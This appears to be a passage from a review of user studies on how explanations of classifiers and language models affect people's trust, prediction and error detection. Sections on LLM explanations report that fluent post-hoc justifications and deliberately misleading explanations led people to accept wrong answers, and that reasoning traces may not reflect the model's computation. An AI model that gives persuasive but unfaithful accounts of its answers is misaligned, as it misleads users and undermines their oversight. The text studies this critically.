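The participants imagined running the social media pages of a company with customers aged 15 to 20. They had to pick out offensive tweets with a classifier's help. Papenmeier and colleagues trained and tested the classifiers on 4,324 tweets, half of them offensive, and used only tweets on which every human annotator had agreed.

The best classifier was a neural network that labelled 97% of the held-out tweets correctly. The medium one was a simpler model that added up a learned score for each word. The researchers deliberately weakened it by replacing every positive score with 1 and every negative score with −1, so that a faintly suspicious word counted as much as a slur. Its accuracy was 76%. For the worst classifier, they retrained the neural network with all the labels swapped, so it learned to call offensive tweets harmless and vice versa. It was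 right 3% of the time.

The highlighting coloured four words in each tweet, and the tweets averaged 14 or 15 words. For the neural networks, the researchers chose the words with L2X, a method that learns to pick the few words carrying the most information about a network's output. For the simpler model, they could read the words' scores directly from the model. The random highlights looked the same but marked four words chosen at random.

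The researchers then tested whether the faithful highlights marked the words the classifier relied on. They ran the classifier on the highlighted words alone and counted how often it gave the same label as for the whole tweet. They did this with four highlighted words and again with one.

| Classifier | Faithful, four words | Random, four words | Faithful, one word | Random, one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
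| 97% accurate | 98% | 74% | 97% | 58% |
| 76% accurate | 100% | 77% | 100% | 64% |
| 3% accurate | 97% | 72% | 97% | 59% |

Guessing would match about half the time. Random words did better, probably because four words out of 14 will sometimes include one that matters. The check shows that the highlighted words were enough to produce the prediction, but the classifier may have used others as well. For example, if a tweet contains six insults, any four would probably pass.

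The researchers recruited 327 people online, and 286 gave valid answers. Each person saw only one of the nine combinations, which left about 32 people per combination. Participants first labelled 15 tweets without help, then labelled 15 "very similar" tweets with the classifier's answer shown. These were actually the same tweets, so the researchers could see who had changed their mind and in which direction. Participants then completed a 19-item trust questionnaire.

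The table gives average ratings of stated trust and felt predictability on a five-point scale. The last two columns give the share of opportunities in which people switched to the classifier's answer, giving up a wrong answer when the classifier was right or a right answer when it was wrong.

| Classifier | Highlights | Stated trust | Felt predictability | Switched when it was right | Switched when it was wrong |
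|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate | faithful | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| | random | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| | none | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 76% accurate | faithful | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| | random | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| | none | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 3% accurate | faithful | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| | random | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| | none | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

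Accuracy had the largest effect on stated trust. Every version of a more accurate classifier scored higher than every version of a less accurate one, and highlights never raised the score. With the 97% classifier, faithful and random highlights both lowered the score by 0.3, more than half the typical spread between people. With the 76% classifier, only random highlights lowered it, and with the 3% classifier, neither kind had an effect.

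Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that a true explanation of a very good classifier can make people trust it less because people expect a machine to reason as they do. A network relies on statistical associations, so the words it highlights can look wrong and disappoint people even when its answer is right. People who saw no highlights avoided this disappointment.

Other questionnaire studies have found different results. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used the same questionnaire for a program that searches for the best settings in a task, and found higher trust with explanations in every format. Participants' familiarity scores also rose, so some of the increase in trust may have come from spending longer with the program. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied software agents that choose actions based on stored beliefs and goals. Full explanations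 lowered trust compared with no explanation. Explanations that contrasted the chosen action with an alternative led to more trust than full ones, though people did not consistently prefer them. The researchers suspect that long or complex explanations put people off, but that can't explain the result of Papenmeier's experiment, where the explanation was four coloured words.

### What people did with the wrong predictions

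People who used the 97% accurate classifier did not behave as their stated trust would suggest. Those who saw faithful highlights reported less trust than those who saw none, but were six times as likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. They switched answers in 36% of cases when the classifier was wrong and 32% when it was right. Without highlights, people switched in 6% of cases when it was wrong and 26% when it was right, so they could evidently tell the difference. Taken at face value, these results show that faithful explanations made people worse at catching the classifier's mistakes.

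This result is based on very little data. A classifier that is right 97% of the time makes about one error in 15 tweets, so each person had at most about one chance to copy its mistake. The rates of 0.36, 0.17 and 0.06 correspond to roughly 11, 5 and 2 people, or fewer if some had already mislabelled that tweet in the first round. The study also used only ten sets of tweets, so all of this classifier's errors came from about ten tweets. One or two unusually ambiguous tweets could have shifted the rates.

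Papenmeier and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between faithful highlights and no highlights. They also take the gap between faithful and random highlights as a sign that truthfulness influences behaviour. This is weaker evidence, because a gap as wide as 11 people against 5 would occur by chance about one time in ten. They call their behavioural results ambiguous and want further studies to validate the measure.

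The 76% classifier made three or four errors per person, which gives a firmer estimate, and the highlights made little difference (0.12, 0.13 and 0.11). Perhaps people who have caught a classifier making mistakes check its answers more carefully, whatever the highlights look like. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest something similar. If so, explanations are most dangerous when a classifier is nearly always right and its users have stopped checking.

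They also conclude that faithful explanations cannot trick people into trusting a bad classifier. They tested this with a classifier that got nearly every tweet wrong, on people who had just labelled the same tweets. A much harder test would use a classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time, on a question its users can't answer.

### Why the worst classifier felt unpredictable

The 3% classifier gives the opposite label to the 97% classifier, so anyone who can predict one can predict the other by reversing the answer. Someone who noticed this could also have labeled tweets almost perfectly by reversing the 3% classifier's answers. Yet people rated the 3% classifier as much less predictable, at about 2 on the scale compared with about 3 for the 97% classifier.

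Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that a classifier's accuracy strongly affects how predictable people find it. This is probably because people predict a classifier's output by answering the question themselves and assuming it will give the same answer. That works well when the classifier is nearly always right, but with the reversed labels it fails on almost every tweet, and each failure is a surprise unless the person spots the pattern. Highlights didn't help them spot it, as the ratings were no higher with faithful highlights (2.0) than with none (2.1).

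So a rating of predictability mostly reflects whether the classifier agrees with the rater. To find out whether people can predict a classifier's output, researchers have to ask them to predict it, as in the forward simulation experiments.

### Reasons with nothing in them

Papenmeier and colleagues wondered whether people who follow highlighted predictions pay much attention, an idea they took from a well-known experiment at a library photocopier. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had a researcher ask to go ahead of people who were about to make copies. The researcher gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% when given the real reason and 93% when given the empty one.

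The real reason worked better than the empty one when the request was to copy 20 pages. Langer and colleagues concluded that people who aren't paying attention automatically comply if someone gives a reason, but start to weigh the reason when complying would inconvenience them.

The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It had 120 participants in six groups, about 20 in each. A post on a statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), counts 1,514 citations and criticises even recent ones as unsceptical. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes reports a partial replication in four studies, three of them at copying machines. Compliance varied with the kind of reason, which would not happen if any "because" were enough to make people comply.

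Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in a mock-up of a phone app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan a diet for their mother, who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, such as that the app used age, weight and height to calculate a minimum calorie intake. The other ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed these details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

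Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. Nine people who received empty explanations agreed, as did all ten who received real ones. Four people in each group that received explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

The groups were too small for Eiband and colleagues to run statistical tests, and the empty explanations had some content. One of them promised that the user would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise. Eiband and colleagues still make a useful recommendation, which is to compare a real explanation with an empty one as well as with no explanation. Otherwise, researchers may credit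 the explanation's content with an effect that any text would have had.

### Random heatmaps on hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, made that comparison with a working classifier and far more people. They asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which is very hard for people. Workers without help were right 51% of the time, while the classifier was right 87% of the time. The classifier was a linear model with one readable weight per word, rather than a neural network, so the researchers could be sure which words affected its predictions.

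One group of 80 workers saw only the classifier's prediction for each review. Another also saw a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the largest weights, and a third saw a heatmap that shaded ten random words. Each worker judged 20 reviews. Workers followed 78.7% of predictions with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one. Both heatmaps significantly increased how often workers followed the classifier, and the increase was significantly larger with the real one.

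The other figures make it possible to work out roughly how much of the effect needed real information. Workers without a heatmap gave the right answer 61.9% of the time. A worker is right after following a right prediction or rejecting a wrong one. If workers followed right and wrong predictions equally often, at a rate $t$, then

$$0.87\,t + 0.13\,(1 - t) = 0.619,$$

which gives $t \approx 0.66$. In fact they followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, which makes the true overall rate slightly lower. The real heatmap therefore raised the rate from 66% at most to 79%, and the random one raised it to 73%. More than half of the real heatmap's effect came from merely having words shaded.

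Workers with the real heatmap followed 78.7% of predictions and gave the right answer 72.5% of the time. A similar calculation shows that they followed about 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones. The heatmap made them more willing to follow the classifier, but they could barely tell when they should. Their accuracy still rose by more than ten points because the classifier was much better at the task than they were. Following a classifier that guessed would not have helped them.

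Lai and Tan also told some workers that the classifier was right about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. These workers still followed it more often than workers who had no information about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times". Without that explanation, workers had apparently taken any statement about accuracy as a recommendation.

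### When people can see that it is nonsense

In other experiments, meaningless explanations lower trust. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each labelled by a simulated classifier. The classifier mislabelled two photographs for half of the students (95% accuracy) and 12 for the other half (70% accuracy).

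A third of the students saw no explanation. The rest saw red boxes that the researchers had drawn by hand and described as the areas the classifier had based its answer on. The boxes marked eyes, ears, snouts and paws for some students, and background trees or indistinct patches of fur for others. Fourteen other people had rated the boxes beforehand, and the researchers redrew or dropped any that did not give the intended impression.

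Afterwards, the students looked at 50 new photographs and predicted for each one whether the classifier would get it right. They also estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Students who had seen the meaningless boxes predicted fewer correct classifications and estimated lower accuracy than students who had seen no boxes. This was true at both levels of accuracy, although everyone at a given level had watched the classifier get the same share of photographs right. The sensible boxes did not raise either measure, but with ten students in each group, a small benefit could have gone undetected.

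People generally give a lot of weight to the accuracy they observe. Nourani and colleagues cite *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), a set of large experiments with lay people, as evidence that observed accuracy affects trust more than stated accuracy. The boxes had an effect even when participants could observe the model's accuracy.

Nourani and colleagues conclude that meaningless explanations make people underestimate a classifier. Their conclusion is fair for the percentage estimates, if students took the question to be about the photographs they had seen. It may not hold for the predictions about new photographs. A classifier that recognises dogs by the trees behind them will probably do worse on new photographs, so students who believed the boxes showed what the classifier relied on had a good reason to expect more errors. The experiment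 had no actual classifier, so nobody can say whether that expectation would have been correct.

A true explanation can have the same effect. *Don’t Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) points out that even an accurate account of a model's logic can be jarring if it doesn't match human logic. Users who reject a classifier because of such an account may have noticed that it relies on a shortcut feature, or they may be rejecting a good classifier.

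People's ability to recognise a nonsense explanation could explain why nonsense lowered trust with the cat photographs but raised it with the hotel reviews. Everyone knows what a dog looks like and can see that a tree is not a reason to call something a dog. Hardly anyone knows what gives away a fake hotel review, so if a heatmap shades "bathroom" and "location", readers have no grounds for calling it absurd and may assume that the classifier has found a real pattern.

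The results with tweets fit this account fairly well. People can tell which words in a tweet are offensive, so random highlights should look silly, and they did lower stated trust in the 76% and 97% classifiers. Langer's photocopier study suggests that people may also not look closely enough to recognise nonsense when little is at stake. But nobody has varied recognisability alone in one experiment, and these studies also measured different things. Eiband and colleagues used a questionnaire, Lai and Tan counted decisions, and Nourani and colleagues asked for estimates of accuracy. The measure can matter a great deal. With Papenmeier's 97% classifier, random highlights lowered the trust people reported on the questionnaire but, if anything, made them more likely to follow a wrong prediction.

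### Wrong scores that came with reasons

An error can also be recognisable but take effort to find. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to judge how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. For each applicant, participants saw a CV and a suitability score from a simulated algorithm. Three scores were accurate, as measured against ratings by six graduate students in organisational psychology, and the other three were 40% too low.

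Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five items in the CV, such as the final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One chart showed that an applicant's final grade had strongly lowered the score, although the grade in the CV was above average. The researchers expected such contradictions to help people notice that something was wrong.

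The charts had the opposite effect. When the scores were too low, people who saw a chart stayed closer to the scores than people who didn't. When the scores were accurate, the charts made little difference. People with charts also rated their understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.04 on a five-point scale compared with 2.58 for people without charts.

Hunsicker and colleagues tested whether people lose trust because an output surprises them. After each applicant, participants rated whether the algorithm had returned the value they expected. The wrongly low scores surprised them more than the accurate ones. In the statistical analysis, surprise accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust and part of its effect on how closely people followed the score. The charts did not make the wrong scores any more surprising.

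The surprise explanation is plausible but not proven. The researchers measured surprise with a single question and asked about trust at the same point, so both answers may reflect one general feeling that the score was off. They also acknowledge that they made surprise central to their analysis only after registering a different plan. These weaknesses do not affect the finding about the charts' effect on behaviour, because the researchers randomly assigned people to see charts or not.

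Participants were not good at noticing the errors. They rated the algorithm's accuracy at 2.72 out of 5 after the accurate scores and 2.51 after the low ones, a small difference for such large mistakes. About 40% of them had experience as recruiters, and taking this into account did not change the main results. If the algorithm had been real, the charts would have faithfully explained bad judgements. Each bar gave a specific reason for the score, and participants had to go back to the CV to find out that the reason was wrong. A final grade also looks like a sensible thing for an algorithm to consider, unlike a tree with a box around it.

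### Written explanations by language models

Papenmeier and colleagues left for later research the important case of an explanation that looks sensible to people but is false. Language models easily produce such explanations because they can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this kind of text helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an argument about such a problem but could seldom solve it. Each saw eight problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

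The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers. Another saw the reasoning trace, the long text the model generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth saw a justification for the answer that a different model had written afterwards. The last saw arguments for and against the answer.

The figure that matters most for safety is the share of wrong answers that people accepted. It follows from two numbers in the paper. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. Since half of the answers were wrong,

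$$\text{share of wrong answers accepted} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}.$$

With one-sided justifications, people accepted 75.0% of the right answers (recall), and 56.2% of the answers they accepted were right (precision). For every 75 right answers they accepted, they also accepted about 58 wrong ones.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
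|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| One-sided justification | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues also counted the accepted wrong answers directly, and their figures differ from these by little more than a point.

Reasoning traces raised the acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by 2, while one-sided justifications raised them by 14 and 5 points. These figures give little support to the researchers' claim in the abstract that both kinds of explanation are "persuasive but not informative" and lead people to accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. Purely persuasive explanations would have raised both numbers by similar amounts. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers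 call "false trust", was highest when people saw no explanation (47%, compared with 41% to 44% in the other conditions).

People made correct judgements 60.4% of the time both when they saw arguments on both sides and when they saw reasoning traces, although the abstract also describes two-sided arguments as the only condition that genuinely helps people tell right from wrong. The two-sided arguments did lower the share of wrong answers people accepted, to 47% compared with 53% for answers alone. In the other conditions, this share stayed about the same or rose.

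Even that difference may be due to chance. Each condition produced only 100 judgements of wrong answers, so two percentages can easily differ by up to 14 points by chance, and the widest gap for wrong answers in the table is 11 points. The true uncertainty is larger still, because one person's four judgements are not independent of each other. Acceptance of right answers rose with traces and with justifications by slightly more than chance would normally produce. The paper's main text contains no significance tests. The experiment suggests that a written explanation makes people more likely to accept an answer, but it is too small to rank the kinds of explanation.

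Palod and colleagues cite two other pieces of evidence for the concern behind the abstract. In an experiment by Kim and others, explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. In work by Sharma and others, people who saw one explanation at a time rated unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than genuine ones.

The participants' ratings of helpfulness show that an explanation can be convincing without being faithful. They rated the one-sided justifications as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, more than any other kind of explanation, even though these came from a model that had played no part in producing the answer. They found reasoning traces helpful in only 56.5% of cases, although the traces came from the same process as the answer. Palod and colleagues warn, however, that such traces often do not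 reflect the underlying computation.

People judged answers more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgements were correct. Confusing traces may have accompanied wrong answers more often, in which case the confusion was a useful warning sign that a polished justification would remove.

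Palod's justifications argued for whatever answer the model had given, but they were not designed to deceive. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested deliberately misleading explanations on 205 participants. In about 65% of cases, participants said they had based their trust on the explanation. In those cases, trust on a scale up to 7 averaged 4.53 for wrong answers with misleading explanations and 4.59 for right answers with honest ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When participants said they had relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 4.47 for the wrong answers and 5.76 for the right ones.

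These figures do not prove that people can protect themselves by drawing on their own knowledge. Participants were not assigned to rely on it, and those who recognised a wrong answer had an obvious reason to credit what they knew. Question difficulty also mattered. On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers with misleading explanations much less than right answers with honest ones (3.69 compared with 4.98). On hard questions, they trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones. Like the workers who read hotel reviews, they had no reliable answer of their own to compare with the machine's.

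## Tests of whether explanations help people predict a classifier and catch its errors

People's ratings of an explanation's clarity cannot be checked against a correct answer, but their responses in two other kinds of test can. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the classifier's output, and researchers compare the prediction with the actual output. In error detection, the person sees the output and decides whether it is right, and researchers check the decision against the true label.

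A person can pass one test and fail the other. The pizza chain's classifier will probably label "Best pizza in Leeds" as a complaint. A manager who doesn't understand the classifier will predict "praise" instead, but will still reject the label once it appears, because the review is clearly friendly. People who know the right answer can therefore catch errors without understanding the classifier. They can also predict most of an accurate classifier's labels. A manager who judged each of the 400 held-out reviews correctly would predict 95% of the classifier's labels. Researchers therefore often include far more errors in their tests than the classifier normally makes, because predicting those errors requires understanding the classifier.

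### Predicting what a network will recognise

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict a network's output for 14 new photographs. Participants predicted whether the network would report a cat in seven of the photographs and a horse in the other seven. They received £8, plus 50p for each correct prediction. Alongside each new photograph, they saw 12 similar ones from the training data and the network's results on them. The network had correctly recognised the animal in six of these, missed it in three and reported it in three where it was absent. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map for each of the 12, but nobody saw one for the new photograph.

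People with maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. Some participants also saw the network's numerical scores for the training photographs, which made no significant difference. Neither maps nor scores changed how confident people were. All participants had a technical background, though not necessarily in machine learning, so lay people might do worse.

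The network was right on six of the 14 photographs (43%), but participants expected it to be right 67% of the time. Alqaraawi and colleagues report how well participants as a whole predicted each kind of result, and how well those with maps predicted the two kinds of error. Half of the participants had maps, so the error figures for those without maps can be calculated.

| What the network did | Predicted correctly, without maps | Predicted correctly, with maps |
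|---|---|---|
| Recognised the animal | 79% | 80% |
| Reported an animal that wasn't there | 45% | 49% |
| Missed the animal | 30% | 44% |

The maps seem to have helped people predict only the network's errors, mainly those where it missed an animal. Even with the maps, people predicted fewer of the errors than they would have by guessing at random. These figures come from only four photographs for each kind of error, and the researchers warn that their design does not support firm conclusions about them. They did not fully balance the order of the tasks or include any photographs in which the network correctly reported no animal.

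The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 84% of these were things a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline, compared with 55% without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background or the colours. A map can show that legs matter, but it doesn't show how far the score would fall if they were hidden, so it isn't enough to predict the output for a horse standing in long grass. As with the sepia-toned photographs, maps also miss properties of the whole image, such as poor contrast, and may draw attention away from them.

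### Belief projection

Participants probably overestimated how often the network would be right because they assumed that it would answer as they would, the same reason that people found Papenmeier's 3% classifier unpredictable. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) calls this assumption belief projection and links it to the way people predict each other's judgements.

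In one experiment, 631 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw 150 photographs and predicted which of two categories a "robot" would choose for each. The robot was a neural network that was right on 50 of the photographs and wrong on 100. When it was wrong, the two options were the true category and the network's wrong answer. The workers did not find out whether their predictions were correct. A person who recognised every photograph and always assumed the robot would agree with them would predict all 50 right answers and none of the errors, a score of 33%.

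Some workers saw training photographs as examples, two for each category. Bayesian Teaching, the researchers' method for choosing them, uses a second model as a stand-in for the person who is learning about the classifier. For each possible set of four examples, it calculates how likely the stand-in would be to reach the classifier's answer:

$$h = \frac{m(x, A)}{m(x, A) + m(x, B)}$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $A$ is the pair of examples from the category that the classifier chose, and $B$ is the pair from the other category. $m$ measures how well the photograph fits the category that a pair illustrates. If a photograph fits a pair of flagpoles nine times as well as a pair of barns, and the classifier's answer is "flagpole", $h$ is 0.9. The researchers counted a set as helpful if $h$ was above 0.8. A helpful set therefore supports the classifier's answer even if that answer is wrong.

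Some workers also saw saliency maps. The researchers made a map by covering parts of the photograph with each of 1,000 random masks and averaging the masks, giving more weight to those that kept the network's confidence in the category high.

| What workers saw | Correct when the network was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and category names (76 people) | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
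| The same, plus helpful examples and maps (66 people) | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

Workers who saw no explanations mostly assumed the network would give the answer they would give themselves. This tendency was stronger for familiar categories. When people in a separate group thought they could tell two categories apart more easily, workers predicted the network's correct answers more often and its errors less often.

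The explanations raised the overall score by five points, but only because the network had misclassified two-thirds of the photographs. If people reacted the same way to a network that was right 90% of the time, those without explanations would correctly predict 80% of its outputs (0.9 × 85.3 + 0.1 × 32.5) and those with explanations only 75%. The explanations would improve the score only if the network's accuracy was below about 64%. Among 1,000 predictions by the 90% accurate network, people with explanations would predict 11 more of the 100 errors but wrongly expect an error in 57 more of the 900 correct answers. That could still be worthwhile in a hospital, where a missed error may do far more harm than a second look.

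Yang and colleagues also separated the effects of maps and examples. Maps helped people foresee the network's errors but made their predictions less accurate when the network was right. The researchers suggest that maps show when a network has relied on something irrelevant or ambiguous. For one photograph of a barn, the map put more weight on the weathervane than on the building, and the network answered "flagpole".

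The statistical results also fit a simpler account, in which the maps made people more suspicious of every answer. That suspicion helps when the network is wrong but hurts when it is right. Maps cut the odds that a worker expected the true category by about 35% when the network was wrong and by about 43% when it was right. If the maps had shown people which answers were wrong, the cut should have been larger when the network was wrong.

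Compared with randomly chosen examples, helpful examples roughly doubled the odds that people correctly predicted the network's answer when it was right, but had no significant effect when it was wrong. People who recognize a barn are hard to persuade that the network would label it a flagpole. Examples were most useful for unfamiliar categories, such as two similar breeds of terrier, where people had no firm belief of their own to project onto the network.

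### Reading a shortcut from a heatmap

Suspicion is more useful if people can tell what the classifier relied on. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether saliency maps show people this. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption printed on it. For one network, the caption always named the object, so the network could use it as a shortcut. For another, they replaced every correct caption with a random word. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, it had relied on the picture, not the caption.

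Fifty Mechanical Turk workers looked at maps for one of these two networks. In each of six tasks, a worker saw four photographs with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About 300 judgements are enough to rule out a large average benefit from the maps.

The workers were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The experiment used two kinds of map, and they never both led people to the correct answer. Workers thought the network with reliable captions recognised cabs mainly by the caption, but it relied more on the picture.

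The researchers propose replacing the map with a score. A user collects pictures that share a concept, such as stripes, and a procedure finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates them from random pictures. The score is the share of zebra photographs for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's output for "zebra". In the caption experiment, these scores closely matched what the networks relied on, but the 50 workers did not see them, so it is unclear whether lay people would understand the scores better than the maps.

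### Similar examples, with and without subject knowledge

The most encouraging result for example-based explanations comes from *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020). The participants were 33 staff members of an American research laboratory, 17 of whom had little background in machine learning. Playing assistant botanists, they saw a leaf and a classifier's suggestion, such as "Hazel", and decided whether to follow it. After each decision, they learned whether the classifier had been right. The classifier was a linear model with an accuracy of 71%, not a neural network.

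The explanation showed training leaves similar to the new one and the closest leaves from other species. These appeared either as photographs or as charts whose petals stood for 14 measurements, such as how elongated the leaf was. Each participant worked both with and without explanations, which makes the comparison more reliable than you would expect from such a small group.

With explanations, people's share of good decisions rose by about 0.84 standard deviations, which most researchers would call large. (A standard deviation measures the typical spread between people.) The share of wrong suggestions that people followed fell by about one standard deviation. Photographs worked much better than charts. The researchers found no clear difference in decisions between people with and without a machine learning background, though those without one were more confident.

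People can see that a leaf looks more like the willow in the display than the hazel without knowing botany. The display made this comparison possible by including rival species. Feedback may also have taught people how to use the display. Feedback alone cannot explain the improvement, because people without explanations received it too, but most users of a real classifier would not get this feedback.

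Similar examples are less useful to people who can't tell which differences matter. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested this with 96 English speakers from Britain, Ireland and the United States. Each participant judged a neural network's readings of handwritten digits in two scripts: the familiar Arabic numerals and those of Kannada, an Indian language. Before judging each script, they saw a standard version of every numeral in it. The researchers matched the images from the two scripts for similarity. The same people judged both scripts, so differences between people cannot explain the results. This makes the study an unusually well-controlled test of the effect of subject knowledge.

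The network classified 12 digits correctly and nine incorrectly in each script. Participants saw each classification with the three most similar training examples and rated whether it was correct on a five-point scale. The researchers counted how often these ratings were right, excluding neutral ones.

| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct readings accepted | nearly 100% | 90% |
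| Wrong readings spotted | 77% | 43% |

Unfamiliarity with the numerals hardly affected people's ability to accept correct readings but nearly halved their success at rejecting wrong ones. Someone who grew up with Arabic numerals knows that a 2 may have a loop at the bottom and that an 8 must close at the top. Someone who has just seen the Kannada numeral for 3 can't tell from three examples whether an extra curve is sloppy handwriting or a different digit.

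Ford and Keane had no group without explanations, so their experiment can't show whether the examples helped or did harm. They cite earlier experiments by Kenny and others, which used Arabic numerals and did include such a group. In those experiments, examples made people judge the network's errors as less wrong, although people still recognised the errors.

Novices may therefore benefit more from knowledge of the subject than from more detail about the model. Ford and Keane describe an investment experiment by Dikmen and Burns in which an AI assistant was sometimes faulty. Novices who were also told why each factor mattered made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and reported trusting it less.

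### One explanation or four

An explanation that seems reasonable on its own may look weak beside the explanation for a rival answer. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared these two situations in experiments with nearly 1,000 participants. They tested two methods that produce heatmaps and two networks that classify images using prototypes, which are small patches of training images treated as typical of a category. One of these networks, ProtoPNet, matches regions of a new bird photograph to such patches, scores each match for similarity and predicts the category with the highest weighted total.

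In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction and its explanation and rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four predictions about the same photograph and had to pick the correct prediction. The researchers removed the category names so that people could not answer from their own knowledge. Participants chose correctly only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

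So the explanations contained some information about which answer was right, but too little to rely on. Most real displays resemble the agreement task, because they explain only the classifier's answer. Kim and colleagues attribute people's willingness to believe such explanations to confirmation bias, a tendency to look for reasons a given answer is correct.

Participants also rated how similar the matched patches were, and their judgements differed from the network's. If a network matches a wing to a patch that looks nothing like it to a person, the explanation may be faithful but still help that person little in understanding why the network predicted the category.

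*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises this design, arguing that people's ratings on fine scales are unreliable, and that HIVE hid the similarity values and sorted the prototypes by category, which is not how many of these networks work. The objection is fair, but the original displays also had problems. One of the networks, ProtoTree, uses a tree of 511 nodes and takes up to ten steps per prediction. Pilot participants found this overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues let people decide only the last two steps. The results therefore apply to simplified explanations, and the complete ones might well have confused people more.

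### Reading more into an explanation than it states

People can understand an explanation and still draw a conclusion it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning algorithms. The researchers explained models that predicted the risk of a disease. They used logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability) and decision trees instead of neural networks because they could guarantee that explanations of these models were true, which meant that any mistake came from the reader.

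For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". Only the first could be judged true or false from the explanation. For example, one bar chart showed how important each measurement was to the model overall. Participants could tell from it whether glucose was the most important, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise or lower the predicted risk, so the correct answer to a statement about that effect was "cannot infer".

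The table gives the share of correct answers. The three approximate figures are estimates from the paper's regression results.

| Explanation | What it stated | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of how the prediction changes with two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of overall importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual: the smallest change that would alter the prediction | 53% | 39% |
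| The whole model, as an equation or a tree | 50% | about 27% |

Guessing among three answers would give 33%, so most people did not notice the gaps. People who drew unsupported conclusions from the bar chart were also more confident than those who noticed its limits. In the Vancouver interviews, one participant made a related mistake when she planned to change her diet because of a similar chart.

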